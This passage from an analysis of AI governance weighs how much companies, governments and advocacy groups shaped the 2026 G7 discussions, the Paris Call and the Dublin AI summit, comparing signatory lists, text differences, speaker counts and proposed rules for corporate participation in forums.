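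The match is real, but governments had their own reasons. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security, and the company shut them down worldwide. Other G7 members saw how easily Washington could cut them off. By the time of the lunch they badly wanted assured access to American models, and Anthropic wanted to be able to sell it to them. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to provide such access. In Barry's terms, Anthropic may have been lucky that the other governments wanted this access. Its influence on the scheme is unknown, and the best evidence of it would be a government that changed its position after hearing from the company.

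### Who signed the Paris Call, and what they promised

Macron brought many of the same people together again on 9 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, about 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the discussion, but the US did not sign the call, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

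Official lists of who signed a declaration can differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI and all four civil society groups. According to Canada's page, the declaration remained open to new endorsements, which would explain the added governments but not the omissions. A map should give the source and date of its list, because someone who read only the Dutch page would conclude that civil society had no part in the declaration.

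The texts also differ. The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian one does not. Companies and governments care about the word because verification means that somebody else checks on them. Someone may have added it late, or Canada may have published an imperfect copy. The drafts would show who asked for it.

The table compares what the executives reportedly requested in June with the three public results.

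| Request | G7 growth statement | Macron's account in June | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards (Altman) | No | Common standards among democracies | A common framework for evaluation |
| Impartial analysis of risks (Altman) | No | Not mentioned | Independent evaluation, with qualifications |
| US-led coalition (Amodei, Hassabis) | No | A platform, with no leader named | No, and the US did not sign |
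| Leaving out China (Amodei) | No | Implied by "democracies" | No rule against China joining |
| Cooperation on cyber risks and bioterrorism (Amodei) | Cyber only | Cybersecurity and wider security | Both |
| Access to models and trade in chips (Amodei) | No | Not mentioned | No |

Altman scored higher than Amodei by this count, although both their companies signed. The scores are weak evidence of influence, because the executives may have asked in June for something that officials already intended to do. Governments had been working on common ways to evaluate models since the early AI summits, and the Call cites an existing international network for that purpose.

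*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) is a good record of what companies wanted just before the Call. It compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI a week before the meeting and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Three of the five companies signed the Call, so a researcher could check whether its text is closer to their positions than to those of the other two. A closer match would not show whether the signatories shaped the text or signed because they already liked it.

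Eight of the ten companies on Canada's list were also among those Chan expected at the lunch in Évian. The exceptions were Microsoft and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Macron hosted both meetings, so much of the overlap in any network built from them would reflect whom the French presidency invites.

In the Call, developers promised to put in place ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to disclose the models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set no standards.

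The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline and required each company to set thresholds. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. The companies had an obvious interest in loose wording, and so did the governments, which wanted signatures on the day. It is unknown who proposed the phrase "where appropriate".

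### Advocacy groups inside and outside the room

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to more kinds of participants than a G7 lunch, but it is difficult to make that openness useful to groups without an office in Geneva or New York. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommended regional consultations, written submissions, hybrid meetings and explicit targets for balance.

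The UN ran a consultation before the first meeting. In May, the Indian research centre CCG and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) used it to ask for concrete commitments from states and companies, ways to hold them to those commitments, and money for training governments and civic groups in poorer countries (CCG and GNI, 2026). GNI works on human rights, but its members include technology companies as well as advocacy groups and academics, so labelling it as civil society on a map would hide its corporate members.

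The submission documents participation but doesn't show that it had an effect. Requests for training and money are especially hard to trace to one group because many governments also make them.

Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, on 14 October 2026, was much less open. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted the speaking slots on the official agenda five days before the event:

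| Speakers | Slots |
|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 |
| Irish prime minister and other ministers | 4 |
| European commissioners | 3 |
| Trade unions | 1 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 |
| Academics | 0 |

Even the trade unionist was added late, after Irish unions complained in July that a summit with a panel on AI in the workplace had no workers' representative. The organisers then gave the Communications Workers' Union a ten-minute slot to share with an employers' group. This is a small but well-supported case of influence over access, because the complaint changed the agenda, though nobody has shown that it changed a policy.

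The summit was a conference, and the count covers only speakers. The organisers did not publish the names of the roughly 1,500 expected guests. The more important text was the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Ireland was chairing the last stage of negotiations on it, and officials working on it could meet executives in Dublin. Carolan's concern about this is reasonable, but companies had already had privileged access when the Commission prepared its changes to digital law. Nobody could therefore credit a late amendment to a conversation at the summit unless the amendment was new in October.

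Some of the excluded groups joined a union-backed counter-summit, whose listed participants included ARTICLE 19 and Oxfam. Such an event can attract press coverage and help groups agree on a common position, but it gives them no contact with officials who don't attend.

The Council of Europe treaty is the best example of how advocacy groups can influence a text even when they are excluded from drafting it. Governments shut the groups out of the drafting despite their protests, yet officials credited them with parts of the text.

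Companies have a separate channel to the Council of Europe through its Digital Partnership. Slides by McNeil quote the partnership's rationale, that companies matter because "they provide and control the digital infrastructure". That is a good reason to ask companies questions, but a weaker reason to give them a standing relationship that the people affected by the infrastructure do not have.

| Participants | Access | Evidence of an effect |
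|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups on the Council of Europe treaty | Observers, shut out of drafting | Officials' testimony about specific provisions |
| Executives at the G7 lunch | Face to face with leaders | A similar plan from Macron, but no adopted text on a coalition |
| Unions at the Dublin summit | No slot, then part of one | A changed agenda |
| Civil society signatories of the Paris Call | Named on Canada's list | Unknown |

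In this table, access is a poor guide to effect, partly because the records of the four cases are very different. An official recalled the advocacy groups' arguments in an interview after the treaty was finished, whereas the people at the Évian lunch are still in office and have every reason to be discreet. The second row might look quite different in ten years.

Exclusion can also matter when it doesn't affect the wording. People who live under a rule have a claim to be heard before governments adopt it, even if they wouldn't have changed it. An excluded group also can't raise a problem that nobody else has thought of, and researchers won't later find a rejected proposal that mentions it. Critics can object to a closed meeting without proving that it produced a worse text, but they should compare drafts before claiming that it did.

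### Rules for companies at the table

Governments can't simply keep companies out. Industry developed nearly 90% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. The paper also argues that the "private sector" doesn't have a single set of interests. A chipmaker, an AI laboratory and a bank that uses chatbots may want conflicting rules.

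The NYU Center on International Cooperation surveyed 32 private-sector actors for *Tech at the Table* (2026). A plurality thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for their own organisations and for the public. This contrasts with how campaigners and lobbyists often talk, as if all companies opposed binding rules, but it fits the 2020 European consultation, in which businesses rated mandatory requirements as important.

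A plurality is only the most common answer, so if the question had three possible answers, 12 of the 32 respondents could form one, with ten choosing each of the others. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and companies that answer a university's questions about accountability are probably friendlier to it than most. The centre cautions that the sample can't establish the position of business as a whole. "Accountability" is also easy to endorse in general terms, and a company that does so might accept a duty to publish a policy but still oppose having to pay for damage.

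*Tech at the Table* proposes three principles for company participation: participation by role, reporting that outsiders can assess, and structural accountability. The aim is to define access, information and responsibility before companies take part. Each principle would burden different people.

Participation by role would mean deciding in advance what a company is there to do, such as explaining how a model behaves or testing whether a draft requirement is workable. Forum staff would have to write the roles and settle arguments about which ones fit a company like Microsoft, which develops AI, rents out computing power and uses AI in its own work. Strict roles would also discourage unplanned remarks that could save a committee from a mistake. A company confined to technical questions in Geneva could still lobby on everything else at home.

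Reporting that independent evaluators could check would go beyond the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, in which organisations describe themselves. Somebody would have to pay the evaluators, give them secure access to models and protect trade secrets. A large developer could easily meet these requirements but a small one might not, so a uniform rule could protect the biggest firms from competition. Limiting the heaviest duties to developers of the most advanced models would reduce this problem, but the forum would then rely on evaluators who may depend on those few developers for work.

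Structural accountability is the hardest kind to picture in a voluntary forum. It could mean that a company loses its seat for giving false information, or that governments write the duty to report into national law. But a forum that expels a leading developer also loses that developer's knowledge, and a legal duty needs agreement among governments that have struggled to agree on much less. Firms can also refuse to take part, as Meta did with the EU code.

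As an easier first step, forums could publish the submissions and successive drafts they already hold, releasing them together after a decision with trade secrets removed. This would take some staff time and cause some diplomatic embarrassment, but it would let anyone check which company or advocacy group had asked for a sentence before it appeared.
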